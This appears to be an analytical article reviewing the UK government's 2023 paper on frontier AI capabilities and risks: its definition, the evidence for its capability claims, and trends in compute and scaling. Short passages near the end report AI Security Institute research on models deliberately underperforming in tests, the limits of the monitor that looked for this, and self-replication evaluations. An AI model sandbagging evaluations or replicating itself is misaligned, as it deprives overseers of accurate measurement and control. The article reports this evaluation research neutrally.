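# The UK government's 2023 paper "Frontier AI: capabilities and risks": its assessment of AI capabilities and trends

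## The paper and its definition of frontier AI

"Frontier AI: capabilities and risks" is a UK government discussion paper about what the most advanced general-purpose AI of the time could do, why it was improving and what harm it might cause. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it on 25 October 2023, and the government announced it the next day, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave a speech on AI. The paper was meant to inform the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, which brought together 28 countries, AI companies and researchers.

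The government was in a hurry, and Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, explained why to MPs a week after the event, in a hearing for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, was rumoured to have cost about $60 million to train. Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times that investment, and nobody, including the developers, could predict what those models would be able to do.

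The paper does not represent government policy. Eight outside experts commented on it: Alexander Babuta, Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano, Sara Hooker, William Isaac, John McDermid, Arvind Narayanan and Irene Solaiman. DSIT stated that the paper did not represent their views either. All eight are unlikely to have endorsed a single text, since Bengio and Christiano have both warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, while Narayanan is a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about it.

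DSIT says the paper "focuses on evidence for risks", though it acknowledges that some experts think some of the risks are overstated. This focus affects the capability claims too, because someone looking for risks will naturally collect demonstrations of what a model can do, and a missing ability seldom creates a risk. DSIT also listed failures, but the evidence may still be weighted towards successes.

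The UK government published the main paper together with two annexes, according to its *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023). The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) after consulting more than 50 experts. *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* drew on intelligence assessments. The PDF of the main paper is titled *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023). DSIT has listed only one update since publication, on 28 April 2025, which added a further annex, the government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. Going by that history, the assessment of capabilities has not changed since DSIT wrote it in October 2023.

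### How developers train a model

Most of the paper is about large language models (LLMs), which developers build in two phases. In the first, pre-training, a model works through millions or billions of text documents, repeatedly predicting the next token (a short sequence of characters that may be a word or part of one). Its guesses are random at first, but each error leads to a small adjustment of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and its predictions improve. By the end, it is much better than people at predicting the next word of a randomly chosen document. Developers do not teach it to translate or do arithmetic at this stage. It acquires any such abilities because they help with prediction.

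Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, carefully chosen set of data. Developers use it to specialise a model or to make it behave as they and their users want. Clifford gave the MPs the examples of biology, where specialisation could be a worry, and cooking.

Developing frontier AI requires data, algorithms, skilled people and "compute", which in the paper usually means the number of operations computers perform to train a model. Pre-training used the vast majority of compute in 2023, and DSIT held that models learn most of their core capabilities during that stage. DSIT put the total development cost of the most capable models in the tens of millions of pounds, and expected it to reach hundreds of millions or even billions soon. Public figures for GPT-4 ranged from Clifford's rumoured $60 million to the more than $100 million that OpenAI's chief executive claimed. Only a few companies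 could afford to build the best models, so any definition limited to those models in practice covers only the work of those companies.

### What the definition includes

DSIT defines frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models that can perform a wide ..." and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It took this definition from the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* introduction.

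The guide says this wording builds on definitions from civil society and from companies. One of these is recognisably the definition used by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft set up in July 2023. According to Google's *Frontier Model Forum* announcement, a frontier model must be able to do many kinds of task and must "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this excludes every existing model, because even the most advanced one cannot exceed its own capabilities. The Forum nevertheless opened its membership to companies that already deployed frontier models. The British drafters fixed the wording by adding "match or" before "exceed".

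"Highly capable" adds little to the definition, because a model that matches the most advanced ones is already highly capable. The paper's glossary omits the phrase. "General-purpose" matters more, because it separates frontier AI from narrow AI, which performs well on one task or a small set of tasks. DSIT did not specify how many tasks count as a "wide variety".

The "match or exceed" test is hard to apply because a model can be ahead in one capability and behind in another. If one model writes better code and another translates better, whether the second matches the first depends on whether it must do so on every capability, on most of them, or on some kind of average. DSIT did not specify which. In Annex A, GO-Science observed that individual models had developed unevenly across domains, and it listed disagreement over how to measure progress among the obstacles to monitoring AI.

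The word "today's" has the largest consequences, though, because it can be read in two ways. If it means October 2023, the bar stays at roughly the level of GPT-4, and every model that reaches it is frontier AI. By the end of 2026 that includes cheap models, some of which anyone can download, and the category keeps growing. If "today" is whatever day someone applies the definition, the category stays small but its membership changes. GPT-4 was frontier AI when DSIT wrote the paper and no longer is, only because other models have overtaken it. This is a strange property for a category that is supposed to help governments think about danger, since a model that could help somebody make a weapon can still do so after a better model comes out.

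DSIT never settled whether the frontier is fixed or moves as models improve, but most of the evidence favours a moving frontier. The summit guide included a commitment to identify where the frontier was and where it might advance to. GO-Science set its scenarios in 2030 and used "frontier AI" in them to mean the most capable and general models of that year. It also expected open-source models to keep improving behind the frontier, which would make little sense if the frontier were fixed, because they would eventually cross it.

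One passage of Annex A fits neither reading. GO-Science adopted the government's definition word for word, then wrote that future systems would need further abilities to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI". It listed better memory, planning and reasoning, accuracy, more autonomy, a better grasp of the physical world and some capacity to improve after release. But the most advanced models of 2023 already met the requirement to match the most advanced models of that year. Perhaps GO-Science thought they were not yet general enough to be called "general-purpose". Or it may have had artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind, roughly AI that equals people at all kinds of tasks, since a few paragraphs later it wrote that most definitions of AGI would require the same abilities. On either explanation, GO-Science had difficulty using the definition in the government's own annex.

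### Hard cases

DSIT's examples were the models underlying ChatGPT, Claude (Anthropic's chatbot) and Bard (Google's, since renamed Gemini). These models varied in capability, even within ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 for free users and GPT-4 for paying ones. DSIT itself cited calculus questions on which GPT-3.5 scored below most humans and GPT-4 scored around the human median. Either DSIT meant to include GPT-3.5, in which case "match" in its definition must mean something loose, such as "belong in the same league as", or it meant only GPT-4 and was careless in giving ChatGPT as an example.

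DSIT classed AlphaGo, AlphaFold and DALL·E 3 as powerful but narrow, and so not as frontier AI. AlphaFold was far better than any chatbot at predicting the structures of proteins, so it was excluded only for its narrowness. DALL·E 3, which makes pictures from written descriptions, is a less clear case. The paper describes frontier models as increasingly multimodal, meaning that they handle images and sound as well as text. A model that only draws is therefore excluded even if it draws as well as a frontier model that also converses.

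DSIT also used narrow systems to argue that progress was fast. Its timeline of achievements for 2022 and 2023 includes picture generation and a system that discovered new algorithms for multiplying matrices. These are good evidence about AI in general, but only indirect evidence about frontier AI as DSIT had just defined it.

A diagram in the UK government's *Frontier AI* includes narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as bioengineering models, in the summit's scope. Such models were a proper subject for the summit even though they were not frontier AI. The summit guide says they were included because nobody can know how narrow or general the riskiest future systems will be, and because general models may use narrow ones as tools. This reasoning is sensible, but it also supports selecting systems by how dangerous they are, which the definition does not do.

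The same diagram leaves "sub-frontier foundation models" out of scope. Foundation models are trained on very large amounts of data and can then be adapted to many tasks. If the frontier moves as the best models improve, the exclusion covers an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone download the weights, that is a few months behind the best. Yet that model can do roughly what the best models could do a few months earlier, when they were in scope, and its developer can no longer withdraw it or see how people use it. GO-Science recognised that open models pose different problems for regulators, and most of the experts it consulted expected that such models would not catch up with those of the leading laboratories. Clifford told the MPs that open release would be one of the thorniest issues for policymakers. The definition does not help with this issue, because a model can stay behind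 the leaders and still become very capable.

The definition is also hard to apply because it covers models, while people mostly use systems. For example, a model may run inside a scaffold, which is software that lets it plan and use tools without changing the model. A model slightly behind the best may well outperform it if only the weaker model has a good scaffold. Whether the weaker model then "matches" the best one depends on the conditions of the comparison, which DSIT did not specify. Even for a model without a scaffold, the answer may change over time, since DSIT also reported that researchers and users frequently discover capabilities that testing before release missed.

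### Danger, rank or a number

In July 2023, three months before the paper, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Frontier AI Regulation* to define frontier AI by its potential danger. They reserved the term for highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks ...". Their examples include enabling a non-expert to design and make a chemical or biological weapon, and evading human control by deception. They chose "could" so that precautions would apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. Hooker, one of DSIT's eight reviewers, was a co-author.

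The two definitions classify some models differently. Anderljung and colleagues judged that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities of this severity, and advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. GPT-4 was therefore a clear example of frontier AI under DSIT's definition but probably did not qualify under theirs. An ageing open-weight model that was once dangerous enough to meet their definition would still meet it after better models had appeared, but would no longer meet DSIT's. Like DSIT, they excluded narrow models, even dangerous ones, because they thought more targeted rules would suit those better. Their definition is difficult to apply because somebody has to establish what a model could do and how dangerous it must be to qualify, and they admitted that their wording was not precise enough for regulation.

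The British government had itself used a definition of this kind. On 7 September 2023 it renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, as a minister reported to the UK Parliament. According to Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the history of the phrase, the announcement explained the new term by reference to dangerous capabilities that could severely threaten public safety and global security. By the time of the summit, the definition was based on how models ranked against each other instead of how dangerous they were. One possible reason is that people who disagree about how dangerous the best models are can still agree on which models are the best. Clifford told the MPs that what frontier AI is had been "a contentious issue before we started the process".

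All 28 countries at the summit signed the Bletchley Declaration, which Clifford regarded as the first shared statement on the subject. The Declaration still defines frontier AI by comparison with today's most advanced models, but it also includes potentially harmful narrow AI. Its definition therefore covers the bioengineering model that DSIT had placed alongside frontier AI rather than within it.

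Legislators have since needed a definition that developers can check, and they have mostly chosen a numerical threshold. California's SB 53, in CounselStack's copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, compares California's rules with those of New York and the EU. California reserves its strictest duties for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. New York at first added a minimum compute cost of $100 million and covered distilled models, which are smaller models that inherit much of a larger one's behaviour, but it replaced both provisions with California's language in March 2026. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, but a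 developer can rebut this by showing that the model is inferior to the most advanced ones.

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date, as does a definition tied to "today" in October 2023. Maldonado points out that no model on the market had crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations when the Biden administration first used it in 2023. Grok 3 crossed it in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will be above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Training compute is also becoming a poorer measure of ability. Better algorithms achieve the same results with less training, distillation transfers ability to other models with little compute, and newer reasoning models use much of their compute to answer questions, which a training threshold does not count. Maldonado proposes a definition based on capabilities, which an official body would keep up to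 date.

These are good arguments for wording like DSIT's. It contains no number that could become outdated, and it applies however a developer arrived at a capable model. Alongside its threshold, the EU's AI Act similarly defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission can amend the threshold. However, developers cannot tell in advance whether the British wording will cover a planned model. They can estimate the number of operations before training starts, but DSIT itself says that capabilities cannot be reliably predicted. This would be a serious fault in a law that imposes duties, but it was tolerable in a paper meant to identify a subject for ministers' two days of talks.

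### The word "frontier" and what replaced it

Some critics dislike the term itself. Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who took part in the summit, complained beforehand that the government had let the AI industry set the agenda and that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI". The second complaint does not hold up, because Making Science Public traced the phrase to news reports from around 2018, quite a few of them Chinese and neutral in tone. In March of that year, *China Daily* reported remarks by the science minister, Wan Gang, on training experts for "frontier AI-related science issues". The term's association with severe risk does seem to date from the 2023 article by Anderljung and colleagues, only a few of whom worked at OpenAI.

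Stilgoe's complaint about the agenda is harder to dismiss. If frontier AI is defined as whatever matches the best models, the leading companies determine the subject by what they build. A policing or recruitment system that discriminates against people is never frontier AI, no matter how many people it harms. The word "frontier" is also rather flattering, since it evokes pioneers and the American West. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* nonetheless recommends "frontier AI" for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but says AI governance should not be limited to those models. This seems about right, and it again assumes that the frontier moves as models improve. The British government has kept the term, and its AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 "frontier systems".

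The paper's international successor uses a different definition. At Bletchley, the 28 countries agreed to produce a "State of the Science" report under Bengio, an arrangement that Clifford cautiously compared to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. This grew into the International AI Safety Report. The first full edition, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), had 100 expert authors, including nominees of 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations, and a second edition followed in February 2026. The report covers "general-purpose AI", which, as *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* notes, is also a cornerstone category of the EU's AI Act. Like DSIT's definition of frontier AI, this category requires a model to perform a wide variety of tasks, but it doesn't compare the model with the best ones, so a model stays in the category even after better ones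 appear.

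## What the paper said frontier models could and could not do

DSIT listed twelve things that models could do in 2023, "with varying degrees of success and reliability". Half were language tasks: conversing fluently, writing plausible news articles, translating, summarising long documents, combining ideas from distant fields and explaining why a new joke is funny. Models could also write long stretches of working code, including new apps, and analyse data by plotting graphs and calculating key quantities. They could score highly in school and undergraduate exams, solve problems from high-school mathematics competitions, answer common-sense questions about images, and direct robots.

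The evidence behind the list is uneven. The claim about news articles rests on an experiment in which people trying to tell the output of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, from human writing were right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. For several other abilities, DSIT relied on company sources. For jokes it cited Google's announcement of its PaLM model, for summarising it cited an Anthropic announcement among other sources, and for building apps it cited a Microsoft page on how to use Copilot. A developer's demonstration can show that a model did something at least once, but not how often it fails. The caveat about reliability is therefore very important, but DSIT never said which of the twelve abilities were the reliable ones.

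### Exams and mathematics

The claim about exams is based on OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a range of exams designed for people, without training it specifically for them. Some of the questions had appeared in its training data, so OpenAI also scored each exam without those questions and reported the lower result. GPT-4 reached roughly the 99th percentile in the verbal part of the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, and the 89th in the mathematics part of the SAT, which American universities use for admissions. It also got the top mark in Advanced Placement (AP) Biology, one of a set of exams that American pupils take for university credit. In AP English Literature, however, it scored 2 out of 5, between the 8th and 22nd percentiles, and it solved only 3 of 45 hard programming puzzles from the website Leetcode. These results support DSIT's wording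 that models score highly "in many subjects".

DSIT was also wise to leave out GPT-4's most famous result, a score in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises a reanalysis by Martinez, who put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of a more representative group of candidates. It ranked at the 15th percentile on the written parts when compared only with people who had qualified as lawyers.

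OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 in the AMC 10, an American mathematics contest for younger high-school pupils. The contest has 25 questions with five options each and awards six points for a right answer, so 30 is also the expected score from random guessing. In the AMC 12, for older pupils, GPT-4 scored 60, which was around the median. DSIT cites different systems as evidence of mathematical ability. One is GPT-4 with a tool for running code, which it used to check its own answers, and the other is a Google model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text. These systems had the ability, but DSIT's list omits the tool and the extra training.

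The most advanced mathematics on DSIT's list was a set of problems written for teenagers. Three years later, AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", November 2026). He found it with Claude and says he guided the approach until the model pulled ahead near the end (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). In December an internal OpenAI model disproved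 the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in "OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere" (December 2026).

### Five uses at work

DSIT also named five ways people had already used frontier AI in their jobs. It had improved consultants' plans for launching products, automated "a wide variety of legal work", supported wealth managers, raised the productivity of call-centre workers and sped up academic research, for example in economics. Only the claims about consultants and call centres are backed by studies that compared professionals doing their usual kind of work with and without AI.

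DSIT cited *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues that was later published in a journal in 2026. The researchers randomly gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group either no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short course on prompting. About half of the consultants then developed an idea for a new shoe in 18 steps, from brainstorming to marketing copy. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps and worked 25.1% faster. Human graders gave their answers an average of about 5.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.4 for the consultants without AI.

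The other half had to advise a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands to back. The spreadsheet figures looked complete, but interview notes contained details that changed the answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had designed the task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong unless someone guided it. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants recommended the right brand. With GPT-4, the share was about 71%, and among those who had also taken the course it was 60%. Consultants who used GPT-4 still scored higher for coherence than those without AI. DSIT mentioned only the gains, although one of its two references for the claim is an article by the consulting firm titled *How People Can Create - And Destroy - Value with Generative AI*.

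The source for call centres is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studied a software company that gave its customer-support agents a tool that suggested replies during live chats. The company randomised access only in a small pilot. After that, managers decided who would get the tool first, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how agents' results changed when they got it with the results of agents who did not have it yet. The version DSIT cited reports that agents with the tool resolved 14% more issues per hour, and novices 34% more. The 2025 journal version puts the average at 15%. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and their quality fell slightly. This is good evidence that AI helped, but the company introduced the tool mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the gains came from an earlier generation of the models that DSIT was describing.

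The evidence for the legal claim is much weaker. DSIT cited the law firm Allen & Overy's announcement that it would work with Harvey, a legal AI company, and an experiment in which Choi and Schwarcz gave law students AI help with an exam. According to Dell'Acqua and colleagues, the weakest students in that experiment gained enormously and the strongest did worse. Helping students with an exam is very different from automating legal work. Better evidence came later. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes a study in which two newer AI tools improved the quality of legal work on most of the tasks tested. DSIT cited only an announcement by the bank Morgan Stanley for wealth managers, and only a forthcoming article for economics, in which the economist Anton Korinek set out possible uses.

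### Abilities that evaluations miss

DSIT argued that frontier models may be more capable than evaluations indicate, both because testing before release misses some abilities and because people can add others afterwards.

The paper's only reference for the hidden abilities, in footnote 48, is *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023). This is an odd choice, because the article documents a failure: a model that learns "A is B" in training does not thereby learn "B is A". DSIT may have meant only that testers overlook surprises of every kind. But in footnote 60 it cites the same article, correctly this time, as evidence of what models cannot do.

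The case that abilities can be added after training is much better. DSIT named five ways to improve a trained model: better prompts, better tools, better scaffolds, new fine-tuning data, and teams of AI systems that work together. It cited a forthcoming article by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), which appeared two months later. They called such improvements post-training enhancements and measured them by compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain benchmark score with an enhancement. If a model without the enhancement would need training compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement helped as much as five times the training compute would have.

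Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and mostly derived minimum figures from published results. For example, Toolformer is a small model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on factual and mathematical questions, and training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute, so the gain is more than 20. They reviewed fourteen enhancements in this way, and most of the gains they could estimate were above 5. Four of the fourteen correspond to routes on DSIT's list:

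| Route | Example from Davidson and colleagues | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Scaffolds | LATS, an agent that writes code | Over 10 on one coding benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |
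| Fine-tuning data | Carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science and engineering, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

Their fifth category was methods for generating many solutions and choosing the best one. They did not treat teams of different AI systems as a separate category.

DSIT concluded that a wide range of people could cheaply improve frontier models, which is broadly right. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%, or $5,000. But training on cleaned scientific text, at 10%, would cost $5 million, and some enhancements make every answer far more expensive. Davidson and colleagues express the gains as equivalent increases in training compute, but the gains are narrower than this suggests. A calculator helps a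 model with sums, whereas five times the training compute would improve it at nearly everything. They had little confidence in any single estimate, though they thought the whole set was informative. They recommended that developers leave a safety buffer by taking precautions before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, because someone may enhance it later.

The AI Security Institute has since measured such gaps in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Two weeks of work on one leading model's scaffold raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold could also reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text processing the old one needed. On a public software engineering benchmark, the best outside scaffolds raised success rates by almost 40% in late 2024, though the advantage later shrank. The Institute acknowledged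 that its tests may generally understate what models can do.

It also examined whether a model might deliberately do badly in a test, a possibility that DSIT's discussion of evaluations left out. Some models can do this when told to. The Institute searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for models that reasoned about underperforming without being told to, and found none. However, its automated monitor could detect only intentions that a model had written down.

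### Reasoning or memorisation

DSIT reported an unresolved dispute about whether models reason or mostly combine memorised text with simple rules of thumb. Its main evidence for reasoning was that PaLM could explain new jokes. This is some evidence, because a model cannot have memorised an explanation of a new joke. But the examples came from PaLM's developer, with no failure rate, and a new joke may still work in the same way as thousands of old ones.

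As evidence of the models' limits, DSIT cited *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) for the claim that models do worse when a question is worded differently from their training data. This understates the study, which changed the rules of familiar tasks as well as their appearance, for example by asking for sums in base 9 instead of base 10. Performance fell substantially, which suggests that models had learned the usual version of a task better than the general method. Yet they still often did better than chance, which recitation alone would not explain.

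The most striking evidence for memorisation is the Reversal Curse, in which a model that learns a fact in one order often fails to recall it in the other. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts that put a description before a name, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when prompted with the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when prompted with the name. When the training sentences put the name first, a model prompted with the description gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. In a test on real people, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases but could identify the celebrity from the parent's name in only 33%.

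The reversal curse is a failure to learn from training text rather than a failure of logic. If the fact appears in the prompt, the model reverses it easily. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found in controlled experiments that the models had learned the concept of inverting a relation, and that training them on facts in both orders largely removed the failure. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, by Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), raised a small model's success rate on reversals from near zero to 50% by changing its fine-tuning data. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, by Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), examined models trained by methods that overcome the curse and found signs that they store "A is B" and "B is A" as two separate entries rather than as a single fact.

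After the proofs of 2026, the strong view that models only repeat their training data is no longer tenable. Claude could not have recited its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had proved it before. A weaker view, that models can reason but also take shortcuts and make poor use of some of the facts they have learned, is still tenable. DSIT's 2023 description of the evidence is compatible with this weaker view.

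### Three other limits

DSIT then described three practical weaknesses and suggested remedies for each. The best known is hallucination, in which a model confidently gives a plausible but false answer. DSIT thought developers might reduce it by connecting models to stores of knowledge, by better fine-tuning, or by teaching models what they do and do not know. The first idea already had some support. Davidson and colleagues estimated that teaching a model to search the web and cite its sources improved its performance on one set of questions as much as using more than 13 times the training compute would have, at about 0.01% of the training cost.

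Models still hallucinated in 2025. In the AI Security Institute's studies of political persuasion, instructing models to fill a conversation with facts made them more persuasive, but a smaller share of their claims was accurate. Training them to persuade also affected accuracy. Developers can therefore make hallucination worse by improving another quality. Mathematicians can use a remedy that DSIT did not list, a program like Lean that rejects any false step in a proof, but few other subjects allow such a complete check.

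Models were also unreliable on long tasks, such as writing a novel. DSIT attributed this partly to the limited amount of text they could process at once and partly to a shortage of training data on long tasks. As remedies, it suggested long-term memory, more such data, scaffolds that help a model catch its own errors, and better ways to divide a task into steps. Models have since improved most on this weakness. The AI Security Institute found that the best models of late 2023 completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and those of mid-2025 more than 40%. It thought better scaffolds and better reasoning had probably both contributed. By November 2026, according to the evaluator METR, public models succeeded half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours. In 2025, though, models still had trouble with long sequences. They could find the DNA sequences needed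 to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering, but often failed to join them in the right order.

The third weakness was missing context. Much real work depends on knowing a particular company, project or codebase, and DSIT wrote that models lacked this knowledge and could not learn it from the data available. It proposed access to private data, more efficient fine-tuning, new learning methods, or simply larger models. One of the paper's sources, a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, described a call-centre tool that already used the first two. The tool had learned from the company's past conversations and supplied links to its internal documents.

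But a model with access to context may not use it well. In the consulting experiment, GPT-4 got the question about brands wrong even when it had the interview notes. More recently, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that AI improved agents' interactions with customers but not the rate at which they resolved the underlying problems, and that it disrupted the best agents' work. This result is less encouraging than the one DSIT cited, and it suggests that a model can learn a good agent's way of talking more easily than the agent's knowledge.

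### Capabilities in the risk chapters

The paper's chapters on risk make three more claims about capability, and the AI Security Institute has tested models in all three areas since the summit in November 2023. Its results cover models released up to October 2025. Outsiders can't repeat much of the work because the institute doesn't name the models or publish its most sensitive tasks, but it tests models from many developers and doesn't sell any itself.

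On cyberattacks, DSIT judged that models saved skilled attackers time but gave limited help overall, because they often hallucinated or gave unhelpful answers. It expected this help to increase. The Institute's finding that models in late 2023 completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cyber security tasks fits DSIT's judgement. By 2025 the best models completed 50%, and one had completed a task that normally requires more than ten years of experience. The best models still rarely got beyond the early stages of a simulated attack on a whole network.

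DSIT said models had "some ability to design and troubleshoot laboratory experiments". It added that nobody knew whether they offered more than a web search, because no study had compared the two. The Institute has since done so, and found that non-specialists who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure compared with people who had only the internet. In mid-2024, less than a year after the paper, a model outperformed human experts at troubleshooting for the first time, and by 2025 every frontier model the Institute tested could do so.

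The last claim was that no AI system could replicate autonomously, which means copying itself to other computers and continuing to run there, although models could perform some relevant tasks. The Institute tested models on simplified versions of eleven such tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. They were good at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. The Institute considered them unlikely to succeed in real conditions and had no evidence of a model trying to replicate without instructions. DSIT's claim therefore still held in 2025, but by a much smaller margin.

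## Compute, data, algorithms and the case for continued progress

DSIT expected AI to keep improving quickly for several years, because developers were using more compute, more data and better algorithms each year. This breakdown goes back to OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018). Most of DSIT's numbers come from Epoch AI, which consulted with the department that year and mentions the paper in its *2023 Impact Report*. The reliance is understandable, since Epoch AI probably had the most comprehensive public database of AI models, but it makes the figures less independent of one another than the many footnotes suggest.

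The table below compares DSIT's figures with newer estimates from four sources: Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026; *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024); *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024); and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Epoch AI researchers worked on all four, so the estimates are more an update of DSIT's figures than an independent check on them.

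| Input | DSIT in 2023 | Newer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Up 55 million times in a decade | Up 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020 (Epoch AI) |
| Spending on training | Up about 200% a year | Up 140% a year since 2016 (Cottier and colleagues) or 250% a year (Epoch AI) |
| Price of computing | Down about 30% a year | Down about 33% a year since 2023 (Epoch AI) |
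| Compute needed for a given result | Halved every year | Halved about every eight months (Ho and colleagues) |
| Training data | Up over 50% a year | Up about 140% a year for language models (Villalobos and colleagues) |

DSIT's figure for data growth was its least accurate. Over a decade, a dataset grows 58-fold at 50% a year and more than 6,000-fold at 140% a year.

### Why the compute figures disagree

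A 55-million-fold increase in compute over ten years means growth of about 5.9 times a year. If spending triples and prices fall by 30% each year, each pound buys 1.43 times as much as the year before, and compute grows only 4.3 times a year. Over a decade, that gives an increase of about 2 million times, which falls short of 55 million by a factor of 26.

The likely reason is that the yearly rates are averages over many models, while the 55 million compares only two. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that the compute used for ordinary-sized milestone models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2010. That is a 4.3-fold increase each year, the same rate that DSIT's figures for spending and prices imply. DSIT did not name the two models behind its larger number, but comparing GPT-4 with AlexNet, the image-recognition model that made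 deep learning famous in 2012, gives a similar figure. Human Progress, a website about long-run trends, quotes an estimate that Google's Gemini Ultra used 100 million times more compute than AlexNet. Epoch AI puts Gemini Ultra at 5×10^25 operations and GPT-4 at 2×10^25, so GPT-4 used about 40 million times more than AlexNet.

The estimated growth in training compute depends heavily on which models are compared. Epoch AI's list for 2010 includes a small vision model trained with 3.5×10^14 operations, and the increase from that model to GPT-4 is 57 billion-fold. For the ten largest models at each date, Epoch AI finds growth of 5.3 times a year, or about 17 million-fold in a decade. Developers have also learned to keep their chips busier, but Epoch AI estimates that this added only about 10% a year, far too little to close the gap.

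DSIT also mislabelled its figure for spending. It described the 200% as growth in spending on frontier models and cited Sevilla and colleagues, who measured neither spending nor prices. The figure probably comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), which found that costs tripled each year across 124 systems of all sizes but grew only about 58% a year for the largest. Newer estimates for the most expensive models fall on either side of 200%, so the figure was roughly right for the frontier, though DSIT's source did not show this.

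### Scaling laws

Developers keep buying compute because of scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's next-word error from its size and its training data. DSIT cited two studies of them. The more influential is *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

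L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The other two terms are the error added by the model's finite size and by its finite data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

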